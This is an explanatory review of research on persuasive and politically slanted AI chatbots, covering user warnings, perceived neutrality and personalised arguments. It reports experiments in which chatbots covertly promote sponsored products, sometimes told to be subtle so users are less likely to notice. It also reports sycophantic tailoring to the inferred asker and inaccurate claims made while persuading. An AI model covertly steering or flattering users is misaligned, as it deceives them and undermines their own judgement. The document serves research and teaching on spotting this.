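Instructing the chatbot to be subtle made it less persuasive but harder to catch. One instruction was to keep all the descriptions about the same length. This removed an obvious clue, because the openly persuasive chatbot wrote about 67 more words on a sponsored book than on the others. Salvi and colleagues did not test the subtle chatbot with a warning, so the experiment does not show how a warned user would respond to a chatbot that hides its aim.

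After choosing, participants could keep their book or take a dollar. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let them decide again. In all three groups with a persuasive chatbot, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points, from just under 40%. It fell as much among people who had received the warning and seen the labels as among people who had not. Learning which books were sponsored therefore seems to have given the warned participants a reason for doubt that the warning had not given them.

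### Knowing, noticing and correcting

Training can protect people from a biased chatbot only if they know that a chatbot can be biased, notice the bias in the reply in front of them, and then correct their judgement for it. *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment* (Petty, Wegener and White, 1998) sets out a model with similar conditions, in which people correct for a bias only if they look for one, find it, have some idea of its direction and size, and are willing and able to adjust.

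Jakesch and colleagues gave no warning, and most of their participants failed to notice the slant. In the follow-up, some participants were warned of the bias before the task but still had to notice it as they wrote. Others learned of it afterwards and only had to adjust their answers, yet their opinions remained just as far from where they had started. This result is the clearest evidence that people failed to correct for a bias they knew about.

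In the shopping experiment, only 39.9% of the warned group reported any bias, even with labels on the screen. Those who did report it were good at locating it, and on average 87.3% of the books they named were sponsored. Some of the others may have seen the labels but not thought of open advertising as bias, so actual awareness could be higher.

Even the participants who reported bias probably failed to correct for it. If they had all avoided the sponsored books, about 92% of the remaining participants would have had to choose one to produce the overall figure of 55.5%. That is implausible when only 61.2% chose one without any warning. Similarly, in Fisher and colleagues' political experiment, people who noticed their chatbot's slant shifted about as far as people who missed it.

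People can sometimes correct for a bias when someone points it out. In an experiment by Petty and colleagues, 120 students read a speech in favour of compulsory final exams. The speaker had either praised their university or insulted it. Students who got no further instruction favoured the exams more when the likeable speaker argued for them. This difference disappeared among students whom the researchers asked, after the speech, not to let their opinion of the speaker influence their ratings.

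In a second experiment, the speaker's likeability initially had no effect on persuasion among students who had thought carefully about the speech. When the researchers asked these students to correct for likeability, the disliked speaker became more persuasive than the liked one. People seem to correct for the bias they think they have, whether or not they have it.

The students were asked to correct after the speech, and Williams-Ceci and colleagues similarly revealed the bias after the writing task, but only the students managed to correct. One likely reason is that the students could ignore the speaker's personality and still judge the arguments. With a slanted writing assistant, the bias is in the arguments, so people have to either replace them with other arguments or guess how much to discount them.

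Older research had equally mixed results. Econlib (2010) quotes a 1994 review by Wilson and Brekke, who found that awareness of a bias eliminated it in some studies and led people to adjust too little in others. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence*, describes a 1997 experiment by Fogg and Nass in which a computer praised people's performance in a guessing game. The researchers repeatedly told some of them that the praise was unrelated to how they had played. These people still rated their performance higher than people who received generic feedback did.

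Knowledge of AI can also make people overconfident. Requarth cites a study in which people used ChatGPT to answer questions from a law-school admission test. Those with higher AI literacy were more confident in their performance but judged it less accurately. A lesson that covers only the first step could therefore leave people believing they have mastered all three.

Mor Naaman, one of the researchers on the writing-assistant studies, told Science News that he asks AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts. This habit does not require him to notice any bias, and it gives him a record of his original opinion to compare with his later one. The participants had no such record when they learned of the assistant's slant.

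### People may have persuaded themselves

These failures conflict with the results of Orchinik and Rand and of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, whose warnings worked. One explanation is self-persuasion, in which people come to believe something because they have argued for it themselves. People who have been warned about a chatbot can treat its message as coming from an interested party, but this is harder to do with a sentence they typed themselves with a little help from AI.

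Williams-Ceci mentioned three ways this could happen. People might feel uncomfortable about having written something they did not believe, and change their opinion to match. They might infer their opinion from what they had written, especially if they had not thought much about the subject before. Or writing might make one side's arguments easier to remember when people answered the survey question. The experiments were not designed to distinguish between these explanations.

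The weaker effect of the static list supports the self-persuasion explanation, but about 30% of participants in the first experiment accepted none of the suggested words, and their opinions shifted too. Copying the assistant's sentences cannot have persuaded them. The suggestions may instead have interrupted their thinking and directed it to one side of the issue. In the 2023 experiment, the slant was visible from the first sentence people wrote, whereas it might have built up gradually if a series of arguments had convinced them.

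People can also resist a chatbot by arguing with it, whereas people using an autocomplete writing assistant can delete or ignore a suggestion but can't argue with it. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, found that warnings about bias against a participant's own party reduced persuasion by 23% to 28%, and that people who received the stronger of two such warnings wrote more and argued back more.

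Self-persuasion cannot explain the shopping experiment, because the shoppers read descriptions that the chatbot had written, much as people read a chatbot's political arguments.

### Weak preferences

The shoppers may have had little reason to resist. The chatbot retrieved five books that matched each request, and the software picked one at random as the sponsored one. On average, the sponsored book should have suited the shopper as well as the other four. A shopper could understand that the chatbot was promoting a thriller and still choose it because it sounded good, so choosing it would not show that the shopper had failed to understand the warning.

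The shoppers also had little information to help them correct for the bias. Most were probably choosing among books they had not read, and the researchers had asked them not to look up further information online. They could discount the praise for the sponsored book, but they still would not know whether an alternative described without enthusiasm was any better. In a political conversation, people can at least draw on their values and what they already know.

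Weak preferences explain the results of the writing experiments less well. Many Americans have firm views on the death penalty, one of the four topics in the experiment with warnings. Warnings can also work when people aren't strongly interested in an issue. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants thought their issues were only moderately important, yet revealing the chatbot's aim halved its influence. Choosing an unfamiliar product may be different from judging a policy, because even people with no special interest in a policy can usually think of an objection to it.

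### Warnings about mistakes and warnings about motives

A third possible reason is the wording. Orchinik and Rand's warning mentioned unintentional mistakes, but also explained that someone can instruct a model to persuade or manipulate. People who expect only mistakes will look for false statements and may relax after finding none, while those who expect persuasion have a reason to ask what has been left out.

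Accounts of Williams-Ceci and colleagues' warning differ. Science News compares it to the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* describes a warning about misinformation, but also quotes Naaman, who recalled telling people that the AI was going to be biased. None of these accounts mentions anyone who wanted to change the reader's mind, so the warning may have covered only error or bias.

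The best evidence that wording matters comes from DiGiuseppe and Robison, who randomly assigned people to different messages before the same kind of conversation. Two messages warned of bias against the participant's party, and both reduced persuasion significantly more than a notice that mentioned bias in no particular direction and added that AI companies try to correct it. That reassurance could have weakened the notice, and the partisan warnings also gave people a side to defend. The comparison therefore shows that a vague mention of bias can be too little, but it doesn't establish that motive is what such a mention lacks.

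Wording is a poor explanation for the shopping result, because participants learned that the chatbot aimed to promote certain products, and labels identified those products. The warning could still have been too mild, since people are used to sponsored products in online shops and may not have realized that the chatbot would also talk down the alternatives.

### Studies too small to detect a benefit

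The warnings may also have had a small effect that the researchers could not detect. Salvi and colleagues planned for about 400 people in each group, enough to detect a difference of roughly 10 percentage points. After they adjusted for the number of comparisons, the plausible effect of the warning and labels ranged from a 15.2-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

Comparing this result with the political experiments requires a percent reduction. The baseline is 26.8%, from the chatbot with neutral descriptions. Instructing the chatbot to persuade added 34.4 points without a warning and 28.7 points with one, so the warning reduced the effect by about 17%. Halving the effect would have meant a drop of about 17 points, just outside the plausible range. A reduction of a quarter, similar to DiGiuseppe and Robison's, would have meant a drop of 8.6 points, well inside that range. The shopping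 warning was therefore probably less effective than Orchinik and Rand's, but it may still have had some effect.

The comparison also calls for caution because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the warned and unwarned groups. The unwarned group took part in January 2026, and the warned group took part in February as part of a separate study. Although the researchers recruited both groups in the same way, differences between them could have hidden part of the warning's benefit or exaggerated it.

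A rough calculation suggests that the writing-assistant study could also have missed a modest benefit from warnings. Suppose its 1,097 participants were divided equally among four groups (no assistant, assistant only, assistant with a warning before, and assistant with a message after), and individual changes had a standard deviation of 1 point on the five-point scale. The margin of error for comparing two groups would then be about 0.17 points. If the assistant moved opinions by half a point, the researchers would probably have detected a warning that halved this effect, a difference of 0.25 points. They could easily have missed one that reduced it by a quarter, a difference of about 0.13 points.

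Both projects could therefore have missed a modest benefit because of low statistical power, but they are unlikely to have missed one as large as the successful warnings produced. Self-persuasion and wording are still the best explanations for why the warnings failed with the writing assistant, and weak preferences are the best explanation for the shopping chatbot.

### Experiments that could settle the question

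The most useful comparison would test Orchinik and Rand's four-sentence warning in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' writing task. To make the result easy to interpret, researchers could randomly assign people to write with a slanted assistant or talk with a slanted chatbot, using the same issues and underlying model. Within each group, some people would receive no warning, some a warning about mistakes only, and some the warning about persuasion.

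If wording explains the conflict, the warning about persuasion should reduce the shift in both the conversation and the writing task, and the warning about mistakes should do little in either. If self-persuasion explains it, the warning about persuasion should work only in the conversation. Both explanations could be true, in which case the warning about persuasion would help writers somewhat, but less than it helps people in a conversation.

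Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose both systems move opinions by 10 points on a 100-point scale, the warning halves that shift in conversation but has no effect in writing, and individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points. Researchers would need about 500 people in each of the six groups, or 3,000 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting that the warning's effect differs between the two settings. If the warning reduced the shift in conversation by only a quarter, they would need four times as many people.

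The shopping result needs a different test, in which following the chatbot leaves the user worse off. Researchers could ask people what they require in a product, such as long battery life in a laptop, and have the chatbot promote one that is clearly worse in that respect. They would randomly assign the warning within a single study and let half of the participants read independent reviews. If the warning worked only for those with access to the reviews, the main obstacle would be that users lack the information they need to correct for the chatbot's bias. If it failed even for them, weak preferences and missing information could no longer explain why people follow a chatbot they know is promoting something.

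## Apparent neutrality

People correct for a bias only if they look for one, and a chatbot's manner gives them little reason to look. Perceived neutrality is a user's belief that the chatbot takes no side. Users can mistake a balanced chatbot for a partisan one or a slanted chatbot for a fair one. Fisher and colleagues' slanted chatbots seemed fair to nearly half of the people who used them.

### Why a chatbot seems to have no side

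A chatbot's reply usually reads more like an encyclopedia entry than a newspaper column, which has an author and appears in a paper whose politics regular readers know. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), a paper on chatbots as advisers, describes an "illusion of neutrality" that comes partly from this encyclopedic tone and from frequent references to "studies" or "research". It also cites evidence that people see decisions by algorithms as less self-interested than decisions by humans.

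A chatbot's single voice also hides disagreement. Ten economists would give somewhat different answers about rent control, whereas a chatbot gives one. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) calls this problem "manufactured consensus" and argues for interfaces that show several views.

Users may also expect machines to be objective. In 2008 the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar proposed the machine heuristic, a mental shortcut by which people assume that a machine's choice of news must be objective and free from ideology. Waddell (2025), in *The Effects of AI Attribution, Source Priming, and Story Topic Polarization*, traces the idea to an experiment that Sundar and Nass published in 2001. People rated news stories as higher in quality when they thought a computer, rather than an editor, had selected them. They did not find the stories more credible or representative, or like them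 more.

Later researchers used three surveys, with 1,129 people in total, to develop a seven-item scale for measuring the shortcut. According to *Machine heuristic* (2024), people think of machines as expert, efficient and fair, but also as rigid and superfluous. Someone who relies on the shortcut may therefore expect a chatbot to be impartial even if they don't expect it to be wise.

There is little evidence that attributing a text to a machine makes it seem more neutral. Waddell gave 820 people news stories attributed to a human or an AI. Some stories were about polarizing topics and others mostly reported data. The attribution made no significant difference to nine of the eleven outcomes, and on the other two, people rated the news attributed to a human as more authentic and trustworthy. In *Normalizing AI* (Jung, Piercy and Spence, 2026), 233 people judged factual claims posted by a journalist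 or an AI news bot. Those who believed more strongly in the machine heuristic saw less bias in the claims, but overall it made no difference who had posted them. In Ballot and colleagues' experiment on health conspiracy theories, people rated their conversation partner as less neutral when they knew it was an AI.

Waddell and Jung et al. each varied who had supposedly written a text, so their results do not show how much an even tone contributes. Tone may well matter more than the machine heuristic, because users encounter it in every chatbot reply.

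### How slanted people think chatbots are

In a 2026 survey by the Reuters Institute, 44% of people who use chatbots trusted news from them, compared with 17% of non-users. Using chatbots may not be what creates this trust, because people who already trust them are probably more likely to use them. *Action, Ease & Personalization*, an interview study by the Center for News, Technology and Innovation, found that few users knew much about how chatbots work, but that users tended to trust chatbots and distrust news media. Columbia Journalism Review reports another study in which all twenty interviewees preferred using AI to going directly to a news publisher, and participants described AI as less biased.

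The general public is more doubtful. In an eight-country survey described by the University of Oxford, 30% of respondents trusted generative AI as a source of political news, and 55% trusted search engines. But fewer than half thought that digital platforms, a category that included chatbots, favoured certain political views, and many were unsure.

People notice a slant when researchers ask them to look for one. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, describes a study in which Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 language models from eight companies and asked more than 10,000 Americans to rate the slant of the answers. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a stronger slant than Democrats, but Democrats also saw one in the models from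 seven of the eight companies. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's, which people rated as close to neutral.

Chatbots could still seem neutral in everyday use despite this result. The raters had to judge the slant of answers to questions they had not asked. A tenant who wants to know how rent control works is trying to understand the answer and may not think about its politics.

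### Bias without false statements

A reply can contain only true sentences and still favour one side through what it includes, emphasizes and leaves out. One answer in the Westwood study, generated by a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was that the death penalty should be abolished because it gives people no second chance. It did not mention victims' families or whether executions deter crime. Hall points out that people can agree on the basic facts about the death penalty and still disagree about which values matter most.

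That answer openly took a side, but bias is harder to notice when a reply presents both sides and gives one more weight. In June 2026, the Washington Post tested six chatbots and counted how many answers gave arguments from only one side. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that 80% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments, compared with 7% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

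These figures depended heavily on the test. The newspaper had told the models to write no more than 30 words, which leaves little room for a second viewpoint. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a replication that removed this limit, then the remaining instructions, and finally the questions about fringe positions, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for resources.

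| Test conditions | GPT-5.5 answers with only left-leaning arguments | Claude Opus 4.8 answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Post's original test | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Replication without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Also without the other instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

Under the last set of conditions, most of GPT-5.5's answers presented both sides but still leaned one way, usually moderately. Arguments from both sides appeared in 81.1% of its answers, but two stronger models that rescored the same answers for any preference rated 72.6% as showing at least a slight preference for the left. Only 21.1% failed to give right-leaning arguments serious consideration. Claude Opus 4.8 showed at least a slight preference for the left in 29.5% of its answers. A preference is not always a fault, because the evidence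 may favour one side. Some questions also had loaded wording, such as one that contrasted government control of college classes with "academic freedom".

*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that automatic summaries of news articles were mostly less slanted than the originals. But 9% of neutral articles from right-leaning outlets received right-leaning summaries, and 6% of neutral articles from left-leaning outlets received left-leaning ones. The summaries also removed slant unevenly. On immigration, 36% of right-leaning articles became neutral when summarized, compared with 16% of left-leaning ones. Someone who read many such summaries would get a more left-leaning picture of immigration than the articles gave, even if most individual summaries seemed fair.

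Selective framing influences what people think. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), participants saw search results on four debated topics, with or without an AI summary that emphasized either benefits or harms. Those who saw a summary reported attitudes, intentions and policy preferences closer to its stance than did those who saw none. Attitudes shifted more when the summary was at the top of the page than in the middle.

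### Historical summaries with an unintended slant

The researchers chose the slant of those search summaries. Shu and colleagues' experiment with historical summaries also tested a slant that nobody had requested. They told GPT-4o only to act as a historian and teacher, and its default summaries of a strike and a student protest left readers slightly more liberal than Wikipedia's did. For the deliberately slanted versions, they used survey data to give the model liberal or conservative opinions.

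After each summary, participants answered questions about related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice. A slant in a factual summary matters because what participants learned about 1919 or 1968 affected their views on labour and education, even though they had not asked for political advice.

The experiment covered only two events, but Shu and colleagues also examined GPT-4o's summaries of other events, including anti-union protests and race riots against Black people. The model's default framing again tended to be liberal, even when the researchers did not tell it to act as a historian. Other models may have a different slant or none.

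Readers' own politics gave them uneven protection. The deliberately liberal summaries moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by similar amounts, between 0.18 and 0.21 points, so conservatives' disagreement with the liberal framing did not protect them from it. The conservative summaries had a clear effect only on conservatives, whom they moved by 0.17 points. Shu and colleagues suggest that the instruction to write conservatively may have conflicted with the model's underlying tendencies and made the text less effective.

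Daniel Karell, the study's senior author, calls the effects modest but says they could compound for people who often ask chatbots for facts, according to AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*. The experiment could not test this, because participants read the summaries and answered the questions only once.

### Telling people that ChatGPT is against their party

If a chatbot persuades people partly because it seems neutral, it should persuade them less when they think it favors one side. DiGiuseppe and Robison tested this in December 2025 and January 2026 with 2,144 Americans. Each participant held at least one of six economic beliefs that conflict with the consensus among academic economists. These included the beliefs that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing, that tax cuts pay for themselves, and that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer job for a citizen.

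Participants learned that they would discuss one of these beliefs with ChatGPT. The chatbot, which ran on GPT-4.1, had instructions to persuade them of the economists' view without inventing evidence. Each conversation had three rounds. Beforehand, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of four groups:

- The control group saw only a waiting screen.
- The second group read a general notice that no AI system is perfectly neutral and that companies try to reduce bias. It advised them to treat replies as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth".
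- The third group read a light partisan warning. Republicans learned that ChatGPT's training data contained a lot of left-leaning material from mainstream media and universities. Democrats learned that it contained a lot of right-leaning material from cable news, the social network X and conservative websites.
- The fourth group read a strong partisan warning, which added facts about the politics of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Republicans read about his donations to Democrats and saw a photograph of him with Nancy Pelosi, a former Democratic Speaker of the House. Democrats read about his million-dollar gift to Donald Trump's inaugural fund and saw him with Trump.

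The researchers measured agreement with the mistaken belief on a scale from 0 to 4. Agreement fell by 1.20 points in the control group, by 0.93 after the light warning and by 0.86 after the strong one. The light warning therefore reduced persuasion by 23%, with a plausible range of 9% to 35%, and the strong one by 28%, with a range of 16% to 40%. In the control group, 34.4% of people gave up the belief entirely, compared with 22.1% of those who read the strong warning.

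The general notice made almost no difference, with an estimated effect of 0.03 points, though the margin of error includes a reduction of up to about 17%. Both partisan warnings worked significantly better.

These percentages may be too low for the same reason as Orchinik and Rand's. All the participants agreed with a mistaken belief at first, and some would probably have given a milder answer the second time without any persuasion.

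DiGiuseppe and Robison also examined how people behaved in the conversations. People who distrust a chatbot might stop making an effort, dismiss its evidence or argue with it. The researchers counted participants' words and had a language model compare pairs of transcripts to judge which person was more argumentative and which was more dismissive. After the strong warning, people wrote more and argued more. They showed little sign of disengaging or becoming dismissive.

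The strong warning slightly reduced general trust in AI chatbots, by 0.10 standard deviations. It reduced people's willingness to use ChatGPT again to challenge their opinions by about twice as much. The second effect is a drawback, because asking a chatbot to challenge one's opinions is a good way to use it.

### Why a partisan warning may be the wrong lesson

A teacher could conclude from this experiment that students should learn which party each chatbot favours. There are several reasons to doubt this.

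The warnings did not depend on which way the chatbot actually leaned. Republicans and Democrats read opposite accounts of its politics, then talked with the same model with the same instructions. The warnings reduced persuasion in both parties, with no significant difference between them. Afterwards, the researchers told participants that research on the direction of AI bias was inconclusive.

People also seem to have discounted all of the chatbot's arguments instead of correcting for a particular slant. A Republican who supports rent control and has read that ChatGPT leans left should find its arguments against rent control more convincing, because they run against its supposed bias. But the warnings still reduced persuasion when the researchers accounted for whether the mistaken belief fitted the participant's party. A lesson with this effect would teach people to distrust a source without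 helping them find what is missing from its answers.

DiGiuseppe and Robison think the extra arguing fits motivated reasoning, in which people look for reasons to defend their own group's side. This is plausible but unproven. If party loyalty were the whole explanation, the warnings should have worked best among strong partisans and people who strongly dislike the other party. The researchers found no significant difference for either group, though a study of this size could have missed a moderate one.

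If loyalty explains the effect, such warnings protect people only from the other side's chatbots, and may make them trust their own side's more. DiGiuseppe and Robison did not test a warning that ChatGPT favoured the participant's own party, so the size of this risk is unknown. Their warnings also made people resist accurate corrections, a drawback that a later section examines.

Orchinik and Rand's general warning worked without naming a party. The general notice that failed also named no party, but unlike theirs, it did not mention persuasion or one-sided selection. The two experiments differed in many other ways, but they suggest that teachers can leave party loyalty out of the lesson.

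### What to teach about slant

A better lesson would explain how slant gets into a chatbot's answers. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) points to the design of the interface, including how it displays sources, as well as to training and system prompts. It also shows that companies have different ideas of neutrality. OpenAI emphasizes objectivity, Anthropic aims for "political even-handedness", and Google has recently tended to give both sides. On tariffs, an objective answer might follow most economists, while an answer that gives both sides might spend equal time on their critics. Students who understand this will not expect a single neutral answer to every question.

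They should also learn that a chatbot can be slanted without anyone intending it. The LessWrong post suggests that models may lean left in American terms because they defer to expert institutions, serve users around the world, and learn to avoid bigotry in a way that makes them wary of ordinary conservative views. These are conjectures, but they help explain why a company's politics are a poor guide to its chatbot's answers. The right-wing platform Gab advertises its chatbot Arya as built on conservative principles, yet half of Arya's answers in the Washington Post's test gave only left-leaning arguments. The test's strict word limit may have exaggerated that figure.

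A chatbot's slant can also change without notice. Metaxa and Engler's monitoring project tests models with the same questions every week. In September 2025, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill to restrict abortion pills, the project recorded a rise in GPT-5's refusals of prompts about abortion. The rise ended a week later, and its cause is unknown. Students therefore have a reason to check a chatbot even if they have found it fair in the past.

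Students should next learn that a balanced tone is not evidence of balanced content. When Westwood and colleagues instructed models to be neutral, the answers used more words such as "complex", "careful" and "sides". People found these answers less biased and were more likely to trust them. Some deserved this trust, such as a Google model's answer that gave strong arguments for and against the death penalty. But a chatbot can use the same vocabulary while leaving out half the arguments. A teacher could show students a heated text about rent control that covers all the main arguments and a calm one that covers only the landlords' side, then ask which text would better inform a reader.

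Students also need a way to find omissions, and a simple one is to ask the chatbot for the other side's best case. In an Anthropic test reported in eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias*, most leading models scored between 89% and 97% for treating the two political sides alike. Yet models reportedly acknowledged opposing views at rates of only 28% to 46%. A model may therefore argue the other side well when asked but leave it out otherwise.

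The tenant from the rent-control example could ask the chatbot for the strongest case a tenants' organization would make, then mark every point missing from the first reply. The tenant would still have to judge whether those points matter, because leaving out a weak argument is not bias. Hall warns that neutrality is "not a panacea", since some questions have factual answers that a chatbot should not soften to seem balanced.

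This method has limits, especially with a chatbot instructed to persuade. Asking a second company's chatbot can help, but both may leave out the same things if most models share a slant. Participants in Westwood and colleagues' study perceived such a shared slant on 18 of 30 questions. No known experiment has tested whether asking for the other side reduces a biased chatbot's influence.

The way a user asks may also affect the answer. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, found that standard tests of political bias partly measure sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. The models adapted their answers to the kind of person who seemed to be asking. The tenant should therefore ask for both cases before revealing any opinion on rent control, preferably in a new conversation.

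## Personalised replies and arguments that adapt

A chatbot that adapts its answers to the kind of person who seems to be asking can also adapt its arguments, in two ways that people often confuse. Personalisation means tailoring a message to information about someone, such as their age, job or party. Responding means answering what the person has just said. A chatbot that has been told a user is a nurse might begin an argument about pensions by talking about hospital staff. Without any information about her, it can still address her worry about inflation once she mentions it.

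Campaigns have long personalised leaflets and advertisements, but these can't adapt to a reader's replies. A chatbot combines both kinds of adaptation when it infers a profile of the user during the conversation. In *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a test of persuasive dialogues, models that received such profiles scored 6.4% or 9.1% higher for persuasive effect, depending on which system had inferred the profile. But language models did the scoring, so the result does not show how people would react.

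### When the chatbot answers the refutation

An inoculation lesson refutes an argument that its author can predict. If that argument appears in an essay or an advertisement, the text stays the same after the reader refutes it, but a chatbot can read the refutation and reply to it.

Suppose a city plans to charge drivers for entering the centre, and a resident who supports the plan takes an inoculation lesson. The lesson warns that opponents will say the charge hurts poor workers, and teaches the reply that most low-paid workers in the city travel by bus. The resident then discusses the charge with a chatbot instructed to oppose it.

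As expected, the chatbot argues that the charge would hurt poor workers, and the resident gives the prepared answer that most of them take the bus. The chatbot agrees, but adds that those who drive are often cleaners and carers whose shifts end after the last bus has left, which the lesson did not cover. The resident suggests making the charge free at night. The chatbot calls this a sensible idea, then objects that it would leave less money for better buses, which the charge was meant to fund.

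The prepared answer was correct. The chatbot conceded the point, which made it seem fair, and moved to a narrower argument that the answer did not address. By giving the answer, the resident had also revealed which argument would no longer work, something the writer of a leaflet would have had to guess.

The lesson may still have helped, since inoculation is meant to motivate people to find their own counterarguments, and the resident did think of one. But the resident had only moments to find a new answer to each new argument. No known experiment has tested whether inoculated people are less resistant to a chatbot that can answer their refutations than to a fixed message.

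Even without knowing anything about transport, the resident could have noticed that the chatbot's reasons kept changing while its conclusion stayed the same. A lesson could teach people to look for this pattern on any topic. The pattern would not prove that the chatbot was biased, because an honest opponent of the charge might also have several reasons.

### How much responding adds

Experiments have had mixed results on whether conversations persuade people more than fixed messages do. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. For GPT-4.5, the advantage was 52%.

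Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored messages nor conversations were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. They had GPT-4 try to change Americans' views in two studies of about 1,800 participants each, one on immigration and the other on teachers' political views in the classroom. Some participants read a generic message, and others read one tailored to information they had given about themselves. A third group had a six-turn conversation in which the model argued directly. In a fourth group, the model interviewed people to help them find their own reasons to change their minds. All four approaches moved attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and the studies were large enough to detect differences of 2 points or more.

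Chen and colleagues told their chatbots to anticipate counterarguments and adapt to people's replies, but the chatbots were no more persuasive than videos that could do neither.

These results could fit together if conversation persuades mainly by letting the chatbot make more arguments. Argyle and colleagues checked that the core arguments were much the same in all four approaches. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the conversations lasted seven turns on average, so the chatbot could say much more than in a 200-word message. The 2026 experiments with debaters also fit this explanation. The debaters could respond to objections too, and the AI lost its lead over them when Hackenburg and colleagues limited the length and pace of its messages but still let it respond.

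### Many facts and a small gain from profiles

The largest test of personalisation is the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which involved 76,977 British adults in three experiments on 707 political issues. The researchers randomly varied whether the chatbot had information about the participant. In the simplest version, they gave the chatbot the person's initial attitude and written reasons for it. In the second, they trained models on conversations that included this kind of information and facts such as age, education and party. In the third, a separate model used the same kinds of information to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies.

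On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to the shift on a 100-point scale, with a plausible range of 0.22 to 0.64. No version added more than 1 point, and other changes made a larger difference.

| Change to the chatbot | Extra shift in attitudes |
|---|---|
| Personalisation, average of all methods | 0.43 points |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 points |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 points |
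| Picking replies with a model trained to predict persuasion (open-source chatbots) | 2.32 points |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 points |

Chatbots instructed to use facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than those given a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The six other strategies tested included appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out the listener's views before arguing. Both depend on adapting to the person, and both worked less well than the basic instruction.

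The researchers then counted the checkable claims in the conversations. Strategies that produced more claims were more persuasive, and each extra claim was associated with 0.30 points more attitude change. Ten more claims would correspond to about 3 points, seven times the average gain from personalisation. This does not prove that the claims caused the change, because the researchers randomly assigned the instructions, not the number of claims. An instruction to use evidence may also change a chatbot's tone or how it organises its arguments.

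*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes a study by Lin and colleagues of voters in the 2024 US presidential election. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The chatbot had instructions to be respectful and factual, and to tailor its arguments to the person's political preferences. It moved support for its candidate by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the shift averaged about ten points, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*.

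Lin and colleagues analysed 27 persuasion strategies and found that supplying facts was one of the strongest predictors of success. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. This knowledge therefore did not fully protect them.

Nobody yet knows why a large number of claims persuades people. Hackenburg and colleagues suggested in 2026 that each claim may add a little, or that people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. Another possibility is that a longer list is more likely to include a claim that appeals to the listener. If so, volume can replace personalisation, because a chatbot that gives 25 arguments about pensions does not need to know which one will appeal to a nurse.

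### The cost in accuracy

Fact-heavy persuasion made the chatbots less accurate. Across the 2025 experiments, an automated check rated 81% of claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it rated 62% as accurate when the model was instructed to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the conversations that the researchers predicted would be most persuasive, the chatbots made 22.1 claims on average, and 29.7% were inaccurate. Across all conversations, the average was 5.6 claims, with 16.0% inaccurate.

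The false claims seem to be a by-product of volume, not the reason volume persuades people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Lin and colleagues told their chatbots to stick to facts, but the chatbots still made some false claims. In all three countries, the chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more of them.

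### Why studies of personalisation disagree

Personal data mattered more in an earlier study led by Salvi than in the shopping experiments. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 Americans debated topics such as school uniforms with GPT-4 or another person. The software randomly assigned each participant a side to argue. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

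When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than when they debated a human without the facts. This means that GPT-4 with the facts was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time (1.812 ÷ 2.812), leaving out cases where the two were equally persuasive. Without the facts, GPT-4's odds were 21.9% higher than a human's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Human debaters gained no detectable advantage from the same facts.

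Comparing GPT-4 with and without the facts isolates the effect of personalisation. The two results imply that the facts raised the odds by about 49% (1.812 ÷ 1.219). This difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). It comes from 150 debates of each kind, and small studies that find a significant effect often overestimate its size. The much larger study by Hackenburg and colleagues gives a more reliable estimate for ordinary political conversations.

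The length of the replies could also explain the difference. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so it had to select a few arguments. They found no meaningful difference in writing style between the personalised and ordinary versions, and suspected that personal data had changed which issues GPT-4 raised. A chatbot that can make 25 claims is likely to include one that suits the reader even without personal data. To test this, researchers would need to vary both personalisation and reply length in one experiment.

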